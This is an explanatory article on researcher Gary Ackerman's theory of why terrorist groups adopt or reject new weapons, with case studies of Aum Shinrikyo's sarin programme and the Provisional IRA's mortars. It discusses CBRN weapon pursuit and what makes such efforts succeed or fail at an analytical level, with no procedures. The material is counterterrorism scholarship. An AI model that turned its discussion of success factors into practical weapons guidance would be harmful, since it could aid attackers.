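# Gary Ackerman on how terrorists adopt and innovate with emerging technologies

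## Who is Gary Ackerman, and what does he mean by terrorist innovation?

Gary Ackerman is a terrorism researcher at the University at Albany. He studies how violent non-state actors (groups or individuals, including terrorists, who use organised violence but are not states) choose their weapons. Much of his work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and he has extended it to drones, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Throughout, he asks why some groups adopt a new weapon when it becomes available, while most do not.

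### Career

Ackerman grew up in South Africa, studied mathematics, law and international relations at the University of the Witwatersrand, and took a master's degree at Yale in 2000. That September, according to his curriculum vitae, posted by the University at Albany, he joined the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California. There he came to direct a research programme on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and managed a database of criminal and terrorist incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials. In 2006 he moved to the University of Maryland as research director of START, the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, which the US Department of Homeland Security funds. From 2014 until he left at the end of 2017, he ran START's division for unconventional weapons and technology. During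 his years at Maryland he also wrote his doctoral thesis for King's College London, *More bang for the buck* (2014), on what leads terrorists to adopt new weapons technologies.

Ackerman has taught at Albany since January 2018. In November 2019 he and the criminologist Brandon Behlendorf opened the Center for Advanced Red Teaming there, the first of its kind in the country according to WAMC's *UAlbany Launching Nation's First Red Teaming Center* (2019). Red teaming means having people play the adversary to test how a plan or a defence holds up. Ackerman directed the center until the end of May 2023. In the center's newsletter, *The Red Siren* (2023), he announced that he was becoming chief executive of Nemesys Insights, a company that several of the center's staff had set up to sell its methods. He cited minimising conflicts of interest as a reason for stepping down as director, and stayed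 on as senior investigator.

As far as the record shows, Ackerman still holds both an academic and a commercial post. The University at Albany's page *Gary Ackerman* lists him as a full professor, up from associate professor on his 2023 curriculum vitae. *Gary Ackerman*, a profile from the state university system (SUNY), lists him as co-investigator on a project that runs to May 2027. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives his affiliation as the company Nemesys Insights. He therefore both studies the threat and sells ways to assess it, which is common in security research.

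### Why so many groups keep to guns and bombs

Terrorists could use many technologies, but they mostly use guns and bombs. An article in Small Wars Journal cites a 2017 United Nations finding that conventional arms were still their weapons of choice, and describes attackers who try something complicated, find that it takes too much time or money, and go back to firearms and blades. The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism* likewise treats guns and bombs as the greater danger. In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) examined a random sample of terrorist incidents and found significant differences in groups' technology strategies, so a single explanation is unlikely to work for all of them.

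The gap between terrorists' interest in a weapon and their success with it is widest for CBRN weapons. In *WMD Terrorism*, Ackerman and Jacome (2018) count more than 517 cases since 1990 in which violent non-state actors pursued such weapons or tried to use them. Of these, 400 involved chemical agents, 107 biological, 55 radiological and 18 nuclear, with some cases involving more than one. They find no unequivocal WMD attack among them. They define WMD as weapons whose effects would exceed those of all but the largest conventional attacks, and most CBRN plots fall far short of that. The count comes from a Maryland database that Ackerman helped to build, so it isn't independent evidence for his views, but it suggests that a lack of interest probably doesn't explain the lack of attacks.

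Would-be users have also had encouragement. In May 2003, the Saudi cleric Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd issued a fatwa giving religious approval for using WMD against large numbers of American civilians, as Bergen (2026) recounts in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. In the subtitle, Bergen calls the subject "a history of hype". Ackerman and Jacome also dismiss the picture of terrorists as film villains who casually build doomsday devices, but they add that changes in technology could shift the threat dramatically.

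Ackerman worked out much of his theory in a paper for a workshop on terrorist innovation, published as an appendix to the workshop's report, *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Ackerman 2010). In it he quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who wrote that technology "opens doors; it does not force society to walk through them." The availability of a weapon therefore explains rather little by itself, and one also has to look at what goes on inside the group.

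### Innovation, invention, adoption and diffusion

In 2010, terrorism scholars had little theory of innovation to work with, while researchers in business, public policy and sociology had a great deal. Reviewers had covered more than 4,000 studies on the spread of innovations alone. Ackerman's paper from that year largely borrows from these other fields. He reasons that terrorist organisations are human organisations, so findings about other organisations may apply to them, and that where they don't, someone should find out why.

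The workshop's organisers had taken their definition of innovation from Martha Crenshaw, a political scientist who studies terrorism. She defines it as "the adoption of new patterns of behavior", which covers new ways of organising cells as well as new weapons. Ackerman adds the definition of Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* did most to found the study of how innovations spread. Rogers counts as an innovation any idea, practice or object that the person or group adopting it perceives as new. By this definition, a group that carries out its first suicide bombing is innovating, even if many other groups have done the same before. Rogers's version also includes uncertainty, because nobody can be sure in advance that the new thing will be better than the old, and much of what adopters do is look for information that might settle the question.

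Invention is the creation of a new idea. Two of Ackerman's historical cases show how it differs from innovation. Dionysius, ruler of Syracuse, gathered skilled workmen with high wages and prizes, and they invented the catapult. Edward I of England innovated without inventing anything when he saw that the longbow, a Welsh hunting weapon, could concentrate fire on a battlefield.

Adoption includes both a group's decision to take up an innovation and the work of putting that decision into practice. Rogers divides it into five stages: the adopter learns of the innovation, forms an attitude towards it, accepts or rejects it, puts it to use, and finally decides whether to keep it. The process can fail at any stage. In the later nineteenth century, several European states acquired weapons modelled on Prussia's but did not copy the organisation that went with them. They gained little, and Ackerman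 counts them among the failures.

Diffusion is the spread of an innovation from one adopter to others over time, as when suicide bombing passed between militant groups. Rogers and others found that the cumulative number of adopters, plotted against time, nearly always forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then rapidly, and then levels off. Ackerman suspects that suicide bombing among Sunni Islamist militants might fit such a curve, because those groups openly copied one another, but he leaves this as an open empirical question. He also repeats the criticism that diffusion researchers have mostly studied innovations that succeeded and paid much less attention to those that people rejected. This gap in the theory matters for his work because he wants to know why terrorists ignore most new weapons.

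### Knowledge that a manual can't hold

Ackerman also draws on Brian Jackson, who had made a similar comparison nine years earlier. *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (Jackson 2001) compares terrorist groups with commercial firms adopting new technology. Jackson's framework covers both the factors that shape a group's decision about a technology and the obstacles to absorbing and using it. An analyst who looks only at what a group wants will tend to overrate it, because many organisations acquire equipment they never learn to use properly. Jackson hoped the framework would help analysts predict the outcome of a group's search for technology, including weapons whose use is improbable but would be catastrophic.

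Ackerman knew of no explicit attempt besides Jackson's to apply general research on innovation to terrorism. He thought Jackson's work was limited because it dealt only with technology and the private sector, and he widened the comparison to military history and social movements. He took the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from Jackson, among others. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as the contents of a textbook. Tacit knowledge is practical skill, like that of an experienced bomb-maker, that nobody can fully write down and that people learn through something like an apprenticeship. The internet has made explicit knowledge very easy to get, but it has helped much less with tacit knowledge. A group can also lose its tacit knowledge suddenly if the police arrest the one member who has it.

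A weapon that requires less skill can be worth having even when it performs worse. The crossbow, which Ackerman discusses for another reason, is another example. It was heavier, more expensive and slower to shoot than the longbow, but a soldier could become proficient with it in a fraction of the time, while becoming an expert archer took decades.

### Why a group needs no genius

Ackerman grants that terrorists rarely if ever invent a weapon, a tactic or a form of organisation from nothing, but he plays down the importance of this. Figures such as Karl Heinzen, a nineteenth-century German revolutionary, and Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, worked from existing weapons and tactics but changed them so much that most observers would call the results new. Ackerman therefore treats invention and innovation together.

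Ackerman's argument rests on the economist Brian Arthur's view that new technologies are mostly combinations of older ones, which were themselves combinations of still older ones. The Prussian needle-gun is a military example. Rifled barrels, breech-loading and the percussion cap had developed gradually over several centuries, and none had transformed warfare by itself. Combined in one mass-produced weapon, with suitable tactics and organisation, they transformed it in Prussia's 1866 war against Austria.

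If innovation mostly works like this, a terrorist group doesn't need "a creative genius on the order of a Leonardo or an Einstein", only someone alert enough to see a new way of combining existing methods and materials. Ackerman concludes that, "theoretically at least", even dramatic innovation is easier to achieve than popular accounts suggest.

Leonardo drew tanks and aircraft that nobody could build until metallurgy caught up centuries later. Someone who recombines parts can only use parts that exist, so a group's options grow as the civilian technology around it grows. Ackerman's example is cheap computing, which made it practical to read and alter genomes. The argument is about having an idea, and Arthur's theory gives little reason to think a terrorist would find it easy to make the idea work. Ackerman and Jacome distinguish a harmful agent from a weapon, which also needs a means of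 delivery. A terrorist may get hold of a pathogen or a radioactive source and still be unable to deliver it efficiently enough to cause mass casualties. They note that, for a non-state group, delivery often raises technical obstacles beyond those of the agent itself.

### How terrorist groups differ from firms and armies

Almost all the research that Ackerman draws on deals with companies, government agencies and regular armed forces. Terrorist groups share many features with these organizations, including internal rivalries and cultural blind spots. The last part of the 2010 paper describes how he expects terrorist groups to differ. He infers these differences from the general characteristics of terrorist groups and does not test them in the paper.

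The most obvious difference is secrecy. A firm can advertise a new product and an army can drill with a new gun in the open, but terrorists have to hide, so they need weapons small and light enough to conceal. They also operate close to the limit of their resources, in skilled people as much as in money and equipment. Ackerman thinks this scarcity has opposing effects. A poor group has reason to improvise and to adapt what it adopts to its own needs, which he and Rogers call reinvention. But it has little room for repeated failures, so it also has reason to stay with methods it trusts. This is about as close as he comes in 2010 to explaining directly why terrorists rely on guns and bombs. He allows for exceptions, because some terrorists expect a long, epic struggle and may be willing to spend years on a weapons programme, much as a state would.

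Terrorist groups tend to be less bureaucratic and less centralised than companies or modern armies, and they have to adapt quickly to survive. Ackerman argues that they are also more likely to have a charismatic leader who dominates decisions and is surrounded by devoted followers. These two claims are slightly at odds, though a small group can lack a bureaucracy and still do whatever one man tells it. Such a leader's enthusiasms may influence decisions more than any weighing of advantages and disadvantages. Ackerman's usual example is Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and was personally fascinated by chemical weapons.

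Managers can judge an innovation by profit and generals by success in battle, but terrorists are trying to influence several audiences beyond the people they attack, including people whose support they need. So a new weapon has to fit the group's ideology and culture, and its psychological effect may matter more than the physical damage it does. Terrorists could therefore have no use for a weapon that an engineer considers superior and be attracted to one that is fairly ineffective.

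The last difference between terrorists and states is in whom they compete against. States often acquire weapons because they fear that a rival will get them first, and much of the theory of military innovation depends on that fear. Terrorists compete with one another for supporters, but their main opponent is a state they have no hope of matching. Ackerman points out that terrorists are unlikely to rush to develop a weapon for fear that the government will get it first. He expects terrorist innovation to begin more often with a particular problem, frequently one that the state's counterterrorism measures have created, and with a judgement about whether something new would solve it better than existing methods.

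Because of these differences, Ackerman suggests that today's terrorists may choose weapons more like the informal armed forces of earlier centuries than like a multinational company or a modern defence ministry. This is why the paper looks for precedents in the history of crossbows and bronze cannon, which it discusses at length.

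## What makes a group adopt a new weapon or pass it by?

In *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, Ackerman sorts the influences on innovation into preconditions and drivers. Preconditions are circumstances that make innovation easier or harder, such as money or a safe place to work. Drivers are a group's reasons for trying. A group can have one without the other. A rich and secure organisation may be content with its rifles, while a desperate one may want a new weapon but have nobody who can make it work.

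### Preconditions

To adopt a new weapon, a group needs someone who can make it work, and in most cases the weapon must be at least as efficient as what the group already has. It also can't conflict with the group's core beliefs. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns rejected firearms for more than two hundred years, and Ackerman repeats the explanation that guns clashed with Shinto ideas about harmony with nature.

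Ackerman also expects more innovation where a host country tolerates or assists the group, or where the local economy is technically advanced, and less where the police are oppressive or communications are poor. The other experts at the 2010 workshop agreed that larger or wealthier groups would find it easier to innovate, but unlike Ackerman, they gave little weight to state sponsors and safe havens.

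Networks supply skills and ideas that a group lacks. Ackerman could support this point with research on terrorists themselves. He, Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer had found that a group's connections had a large effect on whether it pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A group with spare resources can put several people on a project and let them experiment. The group must also tolerate risk, because anyone who proposes a new weapon is challenging the way things are done. Unless that person is in charge, the group's leaders have to put up with him. Ackerman notes that terrorist organisations tend to be especially conservative about tactics, so they may often lack this tolerance.

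### Drivers

A group often starts looking for a new weapon because its current ones leave a problem unsolved. Researchers call this a performance gap, meaning a difference between what an organisation expects to achieve and what it is achieving. For a terrorist group, the gap might open when the government introduces a new defence. The group has to perceive the gap for it to prompt innovation, but the gap does not have to be real. It can come from a delusional goal or an invented deadline.

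Competition and status also drive adoption. Some scholars argue that terrorist groups adopt new tactics to outdo rivals competing for the same supporters, which they call outbidding. The workshop's experts thought outbidding had played a part in some cases but didn't explain the recurring pattern.

Interest in a weapon can also start with a new technology rather than a need. Advances in nuclear physics in the 1920s and 1930s prompted Einstein and Leo Szilard to alert political leaders to the military implications, and the atomic bomb followed. Ackerman thinks a terrorist leader who already likes new technology, such as Velupillai Prabhakaran, who led the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, could similarly become interested in an invention before the group has a problem for it to solve.

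### Five stages, with an invented group

An invented example shows what can happen at each of Rogers's five stages of adoption. Suppose a small insurgent group with rifles and home-made bombs is considering using a commercial drone as a lookout.

The knowledge stage begins when a member sees a video of another group's drone. Mass media spread this kind of awareness well, and Ackerman thinks news of a striking weapon usually travels fast even where other information doesn't. He suspects that weapons associated with the latest technology or with popular fiction attract the most attention. Hearing about the drone is therefore unlikely to be the hard part, but the group won't pursue the idea if nobody connects it with a problem the group has, such as army patrols that keep surprising it.

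In the persuasion stage, members look for more information and form an opinion, and personal contacts now matter more than videos. The group considers whether the drone would be better than a man on a hill (its relative advantage), whether it suits the group's values and habits, how complicated it is, whether the group can try one out cheaply, and whether the results are easy to see. A commercial drone does well on the last two. According to Rogers, these five attributes explain between 49 and 87 per cent of the variation in how fast innovations spread, although his figures don't come from studies of terrorists.

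The information the group collects at this stage is likely to be too favourable. Earlier adopters talk about their successes more readily than their failures, and people pay most attention to ideas that fit what they already believe. A few bad test flights might correct this impression and lead the group to drop the weapon.

In most organisations, the decision then goes the way the most powerful leader or faction wants, though an internal champion can do a lot to persuade the others. If the invented group's commander likes gadgets, he may order a drone regardless of the test results. He may also order one because a group he admires has one. Ackerman describes such imitation as a shift from choosing an innovation to choosing whom to copy. He cites a theory that early adopters mostly weigh advantages, while later ones are more likely to follow fashion, even when the innovation is inefficient.

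Implementation means putting the drone to use. The group has to decide who flies it, who trains the next operator and who acts on what it shows, and it may modify the drone to suit its needs. Subordinates who dislike the decision can leave the drone unused. A strict hierarchy may help at this stage even if it discouraged the idea earlier. Rogers found that features such as centralisation had only a weak overall relationship with innovation, perhaps because they help at one stage and hinder at another.

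Finally, in the confirmation stage, the group decides whether to keep the drone. It may abandon a useful device because its own members used it badly. Later adopters give up more often than early ones, and groups tend not to keep an innovation that brings only prestige.

Terrorist groups may not follow Rogers's sequence exactly. *Choosing what (not) to do next* (2024) compares the Basque group ETA, the Provisional IRA and Italy's Red Brigades, and divides strategic innovation into evaluation, formulation, adoption and implementation. Leadership is crucial in the last two. The paper deals with changes of strategy, so it doesn't compete directly with a model of how groups take up weapons. Rogers also allows for an earlier step, in which an organisation identifies its problems before it comes across an innovation, and this makes the two schemes more alike.

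### Why a willing group may still fail

Ideology can make a group reject an innovation, or keep it from looking for one at all. The Mamluk rulers of Egypt thought firearms were beneath them and recruited outsiders to use the weapons, and the Ottomans defeated the Mamluks in two battles. But ideology may be a weaker barrier than this case suggests. In an analysis of Islamic State's drones, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) argues that groups can often adjust doctrine to fit their strategy, particularly when a technology has already proved useful. If so, ideology probably matters most for weapons that nobody has yet used to much effect, which include most CBRN weapons.

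People who benefit from current practice may also resist a new weapon. Mounted knights in medieval Europe opposed infantry weapons that threatened their social position as well as their role in battle. In the invented group, the bomb-maker might object to the drone because it would make him less important. He could argue only about cost and reliability, and might be correct on both.

A group also has to keep operating while it learns to use a new weapon. Ackerman compares this with a company that believes in a future product but has shareholders to satisfy today. Terrorists have supporters who expect attacks, so leaders may refuse to divert people and money to a weapon that won't be ready until next year. This discourages slow, difficult projects far more than it discourages using a drone that someone can learn to fly within days. The need for tacit knowledge adds delay, because someone who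 has it must usually teach it in person.

A group may have a weapon and know how to operate it but still be unable to fight with it. Ackerman reports a near-consensus among military scholars that an adopter needs both "hardware", the physical weapon, and "software", the training, doctrine and organisation that go with it. Although the Maratha Confederacy in India faced a real threat to its survival and was eager to adopt gunpowder weapons, it never fitted them properly into its way of fighting, and its artillery performed poorly against the British at Assaye.

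New users also tend to treat a new weapon as a version of an old one. Armies first used the arquebus, an early handgun, as a substitute for the longbow, and the tank as a moving shield for infantry. They learned only later what else these weapons could do. An analyst who watches a group's clumsy first attempts could therefore underestimate what the group will manage later.

### The Bass model of diffusion

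So far this has been about one group's decision. To describe how an innovation spreads through a whole population, Ackerman cites several mathematical models, including one that Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of consumer durables. For each period, it gives

new adopters = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

M is the number of groups that will eventually adopt the weapon, and N is the number that have already adopted it when the period begins, so M − N groups have yet to adopt. The symbol p stands for influence from outside the population, such as news coverage, and q stands for imitation. Multiplying q by N/M, the share of eventual adopters that already have the weapon, makes the pressure to imitate grow as the weapon spreads.

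Take some invented values: M = 100 groups, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, with no adopters at the start.

| Period | N at the start | p + qN/M | M − N | New adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.15 | 90 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 23.5 | 0.2175 | 76.5 | 16.6 |

After three periods, about 40 groups have adopted. (The model deals in averages, so it can give fractions of a group.) Adoption speeds up at first, even though fewer groups remain, because each remaining group has more examples to copy. It slows later because few groups are left. When 80 groups have adopted, the first bracket has risen to 0.5, but the 20 remaining groups yield only 10 new adopters. The running total follows the familiar S-curve. Without imitation (q = 0), adoption would slow from the start, with 10, 9 and 8.1 new adopters in the first three periods, and the curve would have no S shape.

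Rogers thought that once adoption had passed somewhere between 10 and 20 per cent, it was often impossible to stop. Writers on high technology describe a "chasm" just before adoption accelerates, when enthusiasts have already bought the product but the practical majority is waiting for proof that it works, and many products never get past this stage.

Ackerman grants that diffusion models have been quite accurate in many settings, but warns that they explain little beyond the speed of adoption and rest on assumptions that rarely hold in practice. He leaves open whether adoption by terrorist groups follows an S-curve.

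The formula has two further problems for this purpose, which he doesn't discuss. Nobody knows M in advance, and it would be hard to estimate with a few dozen secretive groups. The model also assumes that all M groups eventually adopt, so it leaves out groups that consider a weapon and turn it down.

### Work after the 2010 paper

Ackerman returned to the subject in his 2014 dissertation and in a chapter, "The Theoretical Underpinnings of Terrorist Innovation Decisions", in *Understanding Terrorism Innovation and Learning*, edited by Ranstorp and Normark (2015). The public descriptions of both works are too brief to show whether he added to the 2010 framework or changed it.

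START's *innovation and technology* page names Ackerman and Jeffrey Bale as the investigators on a project that is separate from the dissertation but has almost the same title. Their findings are close to those of the 2010 paper. They report that terrorists will probably recognise the usefulness of new technologies quickly, but that cultural resistance and inertia can be very strong, and that a group needs both hardware and software.

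The project also asked a panel of experts for forecasts. The panel thought terrorists would more likely than not be able to obtain the materials and equipment for biological weapons by the end of 2010, and for nuclear weapons by 2021. It called the chance of a successful catastrophic attack within 25 years "substantial". These forecasts were collective judgements and can't be used to test the list of preconditions and drivers, which doesn't predict dates.

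In 2019 Ackerman turned to technology transfer, the movement of equipment and know-how from one holder to another. In *Modelling Terrorist Technology Transfer*, Earnhardt and Ackerman (2019) reviewed the existing research, built the first version of a model called T3, and applied it to an emerging threat. The chapter appeared in *On the Horizon* (Ackerman, Burnett and colleagues, 2019), a collection of papers for US national security officials. T3 focuses on transfer itself, which the 2010 paper treats mainly as an obstacle to adoption.

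START's *Motivations, Mechanisms and Determinants of Terrorist Technology Transfer* calls T3 a preliminary framework and mentions two pilot case studies, one on drones and one on production technology related to the opioid carfentanil. Earnhardt and Ackerman think T3 could eventually give police and intelligence agencies practical tools.

### Can such a long list ever be wrong?

The 2010 paper lists 26 preconditions, drivers and barriers, some of them overlapping. Several can either encourage or discourage adoption. A shortage of money encourages a group to improvise but discourages it from experimenting. A strong leader can force a new weapon on his followers or forbid them to use it. An analyst can point to the army patrols if the invented group adopts its drone, or to the jealous bomb-maker if it doesn't. Either explanation is weak because the analyst could have explained the opposite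 outcome just as easily.

Ackerman says that researchers have not unequivocally shown any of the factors behind innovation to be necessary or sufficient, and that how far the findings apply to terrorists is "an empirical matter". He also warns of hindsight bias in his own use of historical examples. He offers the framework as a source of hypotheses, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished theory.

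This answers the charge of overclaiming but leaves most of the objection about flexibility unanswered. If no factor is necessary or sufficient, then neither a group that innovates without one of them nor a group that has one and doesn't innovate is evidence against the list. Technical feasibility seems to be the one exception, since Ackerman calls it the *sine qua non* of innovation, but it is true more or less by definition that a group can't successfully use a weapon it is incapable of using.

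A related problem is that relative advantage depends on how much better the weapon seems to the group, which outsiders can seldom observe directly. If they infer it from the group's adoption of the weapon, their reasoning is circular. They would need evidence of what members thought before the decision, such as captured documents or testimony.

Shorter lists of factors can also be hard to test. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a model by the researcher Dass, in which innovation happens when intent and capacity align. This is a bolder claim because it makes both necessary. But if the only sign that they have aligned is that the group has innovated, the model is no easier to test than Ackerman's. The Council of Europe (2025) sorts the reasons for terrorist innovation into internal and external factors, which is a reasonable way to organise a discussion but doesn't predict anything by itself.

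A better test would be to choose a few factors, predict whether each makes adoption more or less likely, and then examine both groups that adopted the innovation and groups that rejected it. Horowitz did something like this for suicide terrorism in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, examining the whole population of terrorist groups. He found that links between groups and the amount of organisational change required both significantly affected adoption. These factors correspond closely to Ackerman's points about networks and software, so at least part of the framework can be tested and has some support. But suicide bombing is a single tactic, and it needs much less equipment than most of the weapons Ackerman worries about.

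For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. Analysts can use it to find questions they might well miss if they looked only at the weapon, such as who would train the operators or whether the group can go six months without an attack. The framework doesn't specify how much weight to give each answer.

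## How well do past cases fit his account?

The terrorism scholar Adam Dolnik judges that Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other group to combining a wish for mass destruction with the means to cause it. Members of the Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Dolnik studied the case for the 2010 workshop on terrorist innovation, and his paper appears alongside Ackerman's in *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*. Ackerman often uses Aum as an example, so it is a fair first test of his account, although a group this unusual could fit the account for reasons that don't apply to other groups.

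### Aum Shinrikyo's path to the Tokyo attack

Chizuo Matsumoto founded Aum in 1984. In 1987 he took the name Shoko Asahara and claimed that God had asked him to lead an army. Members committed their first murder in late 1988, to cover up the accidental death of a follower. In 1990 Aum ran for about 25 seats in the Japanese parliament and spent $7 million on the campaign. It received 1,783 votes in Asahara's district, where more than 1,800 eligible voters belonged to the cult.

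Aum lost members and money because of the defeat, and the authorities were also investigating it for land fraud. Asahara concluded that a global conspiracy was working against him and told his closest followers to prepare for war. Soon afterwards the cult attempted a biological attack in Tokyo, which nobody noticed. Its leaders had organised a conference on a distant island to get ordinary members out of the city. The conference brought in hundreds of recruits and a lot of money, and for about two years Asahara said little about Armageddon.

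By early 1993 he was predicting it again. That summer Aum made four more biological attacks, none of which hurt anyone, while its chemists worked on sarin. In the spring of 1994 Aum tried twice to kill the leader of a rival sect and nearly killed its own security chief instead. In June, members went to Matsumoto to kill three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute. The judges survived, but the attack killed seven people and seriously injured 144, and the police blamed an innocent man for it.

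On New Year's Day 1995, Japan's largest newspaper linked Aum to sarin, and the cult hurriedly destroyed most of its $30 million chemical programme. Members inside the police then told Aum that its compounds would be raided on 21 March. On 20 March it attacked five trains on three subway lines, which delayed the raids by one day. Dolnik's 2010 count was 12 dead and 1,039 injured, and the toll has since risen slightly.

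### Why Aum wanted these weapons

The election defeat looks like a good example of a performance gap, and the workshop's organisers traced Aum's drive for chemical weapons to it. Dolnik's chronology only partly supports them. The cult had killed people before the election, tried biological weapons first, and took up sarin three years later. Asahara's interest in mass killing did wane while recruits and money were coming in, which fits the idea of a gap. But losing an election doesn't explain why a group would turn to nerve agents when it could have bought rifles.

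Ackerman points to Asahara's fascination with chemical weapons. Dolnik also considers fascination the most important force behind Aum's innovation, but he describes a fascination mostly with grander weapons, such as nuclear bombs, giant lasers and earthquake machines. Cult members even visited an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, according to NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Asahara settled for chemical and biological weapons. One of his chemists, Masami Tsuchiya, suggested sarin, and the cult came to revere it only after it had killed people in Matsumoto. A 1994 pamphlet contained songs praising it. So at least some of the cult's attachment to sarin developed too late to have caused the decision to make it.

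Aum's ideology mattered too. Asahara taught that people killed on his orders would be reborn on a higher spiritual plane, so his followers could think of murder as helping the victim. Aum also had no outside supporters whom a massacre might put off. Most terrorist groups have such supporters, and Ackerman expects this to influence their choice of weapons.

Dolnik thinks Aum could have killed many more people with truck bombs. But truck bombs couldn't bring about the end of the world, and Asahara believed something more advanced might. This supports Ackerman's point that relative advantage depends on how the group sees a weapon.

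Aum fits less well with his expectation that terrorist innovation often begins with a problem created by the state's defences. Before 1995 the Japanese authorities had taken hardly any measures against the cult, and Dolnik finds that countermeasures had little influence on its decision to innovate. But police pressure explains the date of the subway attack. It also helps to explain the choice of weapon, because another biological attempt had failed five days earlier and sarin was the only agent that had worked for Aum in a large attack.

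### Why it achieved so little

Aum had nearly all of Ackerman's preconditions. Dolnik puts its budget at around $1 billion and counts 26 university-trained scientists among its members. It operated in one of the world's most technically advanced countries and owned land where it could experiment. As a registered religion, it could accuse the police of persecution if they investigated too closely. Making poison gas wasn't illegal in Japan before 1995. Aum set out to end the world, but it killed fewer people in Tokyo than many ordinary bombs have.

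One reason was that Aum's specialists lacked tacit knowledge. They understood the published science but had little practical experience of making weapons, especially biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" and judged chemical weapons more accessible. This fits the record, since all of Aum's biological attacks failed and some of its chemical attacks killed people.

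Asahara was another obstacle. Scientists who treated him as a god promised what he asked for, felt ashamed when they failed, and promised more. Dolnik thinks their wish to please him overrode their scientific judgement. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's chemical and nuclear programmes, likewise blame unchecked fantasy, capricious leadership and the constraints of the cult's ideology.

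Aum's case complicates the idea that a strict hierarchy helps at the implementation stage. Its leader supplied the ambition, but his authority then hindered the work. A leader's enthusiasm may be better evidence that a group will try something new than that it will succeed.

The nonproliferation researcher Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that failure didn't deter Aum. The cult also seems to have learned little from its failures. Somebody usually finds a bomb that fails to explode, but a failed attack with an invisible agent may leave no trace. Dolnik points out that this made failure less risky for Aum. It probably also made it harder for the cult's scientists to find out what had gone wrong.

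### The Provisional IRA's mortars

The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, is a useful contrast because it improved one kind of weapon for decades. *The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Development of Mortars* (Ackerman, 2016) traces the group's home-made mortars through almost all of its operational life. The study is an abridged part of Ackerman's doctoral thesis.

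Ackerman concludes that the IRA's mortar programme arose from "tactical necessity". The IRA faced an army and a police force that worked from guarded bases, and mortars let it hit those bases without getting inside. He attributes the programme's success to good organisation and to the group's access to materials, expertise and places to work.

We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, describes a series of IRA designs that began in the early 1970s and ran to a Mark 16, with the Mark 15 as the largest mortar. The IRA used these weapons against barracks and bases, and against the prime minister's residence at 10 Downing Street. Judging by the numbering, the programme mainly took time, and the group had to keep its skilled people and workplaces hidden for years. But it could keep fighting with each version while it developed the next. An attack on a barracks also showed fairly clearly whether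 the latest design worked.

Ackerman's framework explains the IRA better than it explains Aum. The IRA had a real problem, a weapon that suited its existing way of fighting, and people who could pass on their skills. However, Ackerman developed his account of the IRA in the same years as his general theory, so the fit is weaker evidence than if another researcher had found it independently.

### Six engineering projects compared

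The mortar study appeared in *Designing Danger* (2016), a special issue of the Journal of Strategic Security on complex engineering by violent non-state actors. Nehorayoff and colleagues' article on Aum is in the same issue. The other four studies cover the submarines of the Colombian rebel group FARC, the radio network that the Zetas crime organisation built across Mexico, Hamas's tunnels from Gaza into Israel, and the nuclear smuggling network of A.Q. Khan.

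In the closing article, Ackerman (2016) compares all six cases. He finds that at least some such groups are capable of "genuinely impressive feats of engineering", even while security forces are hunting them. He is judging whether they can build things that work, which a group can do without getting any closer to its political aims. Aum, for example, made a nerve agent that killed people but failed completely to achieve its own goals.

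According to START's summary, Ackerman expects groups to attempt complex engineering when their situation has changed, their existing technology can't make up for the change, and they can't get what they need from someone else. He thinks this combination was arguably a key driver for three of the six cases, the IRA, FARC and the Zetas. Aum isn't among them.

He also suggests five traits of groups that are likely to attempt such projects and succeed. They take risks, commit substantial resources for a long time, have a specialised unit working somewhere fairly safe, persevere after setbacks, and have the necessary expertise or can easily get it.

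Aum almost certainly had the first and third of these traits, and it had the money. It persevered in the sense that it kept attacking, though NTI describes short attention spans in both its arms buying and its later biological work. Its expertise looked impressive but proved inadequate in practice. An analyst scoring the cult in 1994 could easily have given it five out of five and expected far more than it achieved. The list of traits would be more useful if it specified practical experience and included a leader willing to hear that something doesn't work.

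The choice of cases limits what the comparison can show. All six organisations went ahead with their engineering projects, so the study includes no group that faced similar pressures and decided against one. If many groups that decided against engineering also took risks and had money, those traits wouldn't distinguish the groups that tried it. Ackerman presents his conclusions as hypotheses that need further research.

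### What the statistics can and can't show

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing groups that pursued a weapon with groups that didn't. Ackerman and the political scientist Victor Asal did this with co-authors in two articles on CBRN weapons, *Connections Can Be Toxic* (2012) and *Breaking Taboos* (2022). Ackerman's 2010 point about the influence of a group's connections was also based on work with Asal.

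The main limitation of such work is that very few groups have pursued these weapons, so a few errors in the data can change the result substantially. In an invented sample of 400 groups, 100 have many allies, and 10 of those 100 sought CBRN weapons, as did 10 of the other 300. The rates are 10 per cent for the well-connected groups and 3.3 per cent for the others, a ratio of about three. If three of the plots by well-connected groups turn out to be rumours, their rate falls to 7 per cent and the ratio to about two.

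Counting incidents instead of groups gives a larger sample, but one peculiar cult, Aum, could then strongly influence the results. According to Dolnik, Aum alone made more than a dozen attempts with chemical or biological agents.

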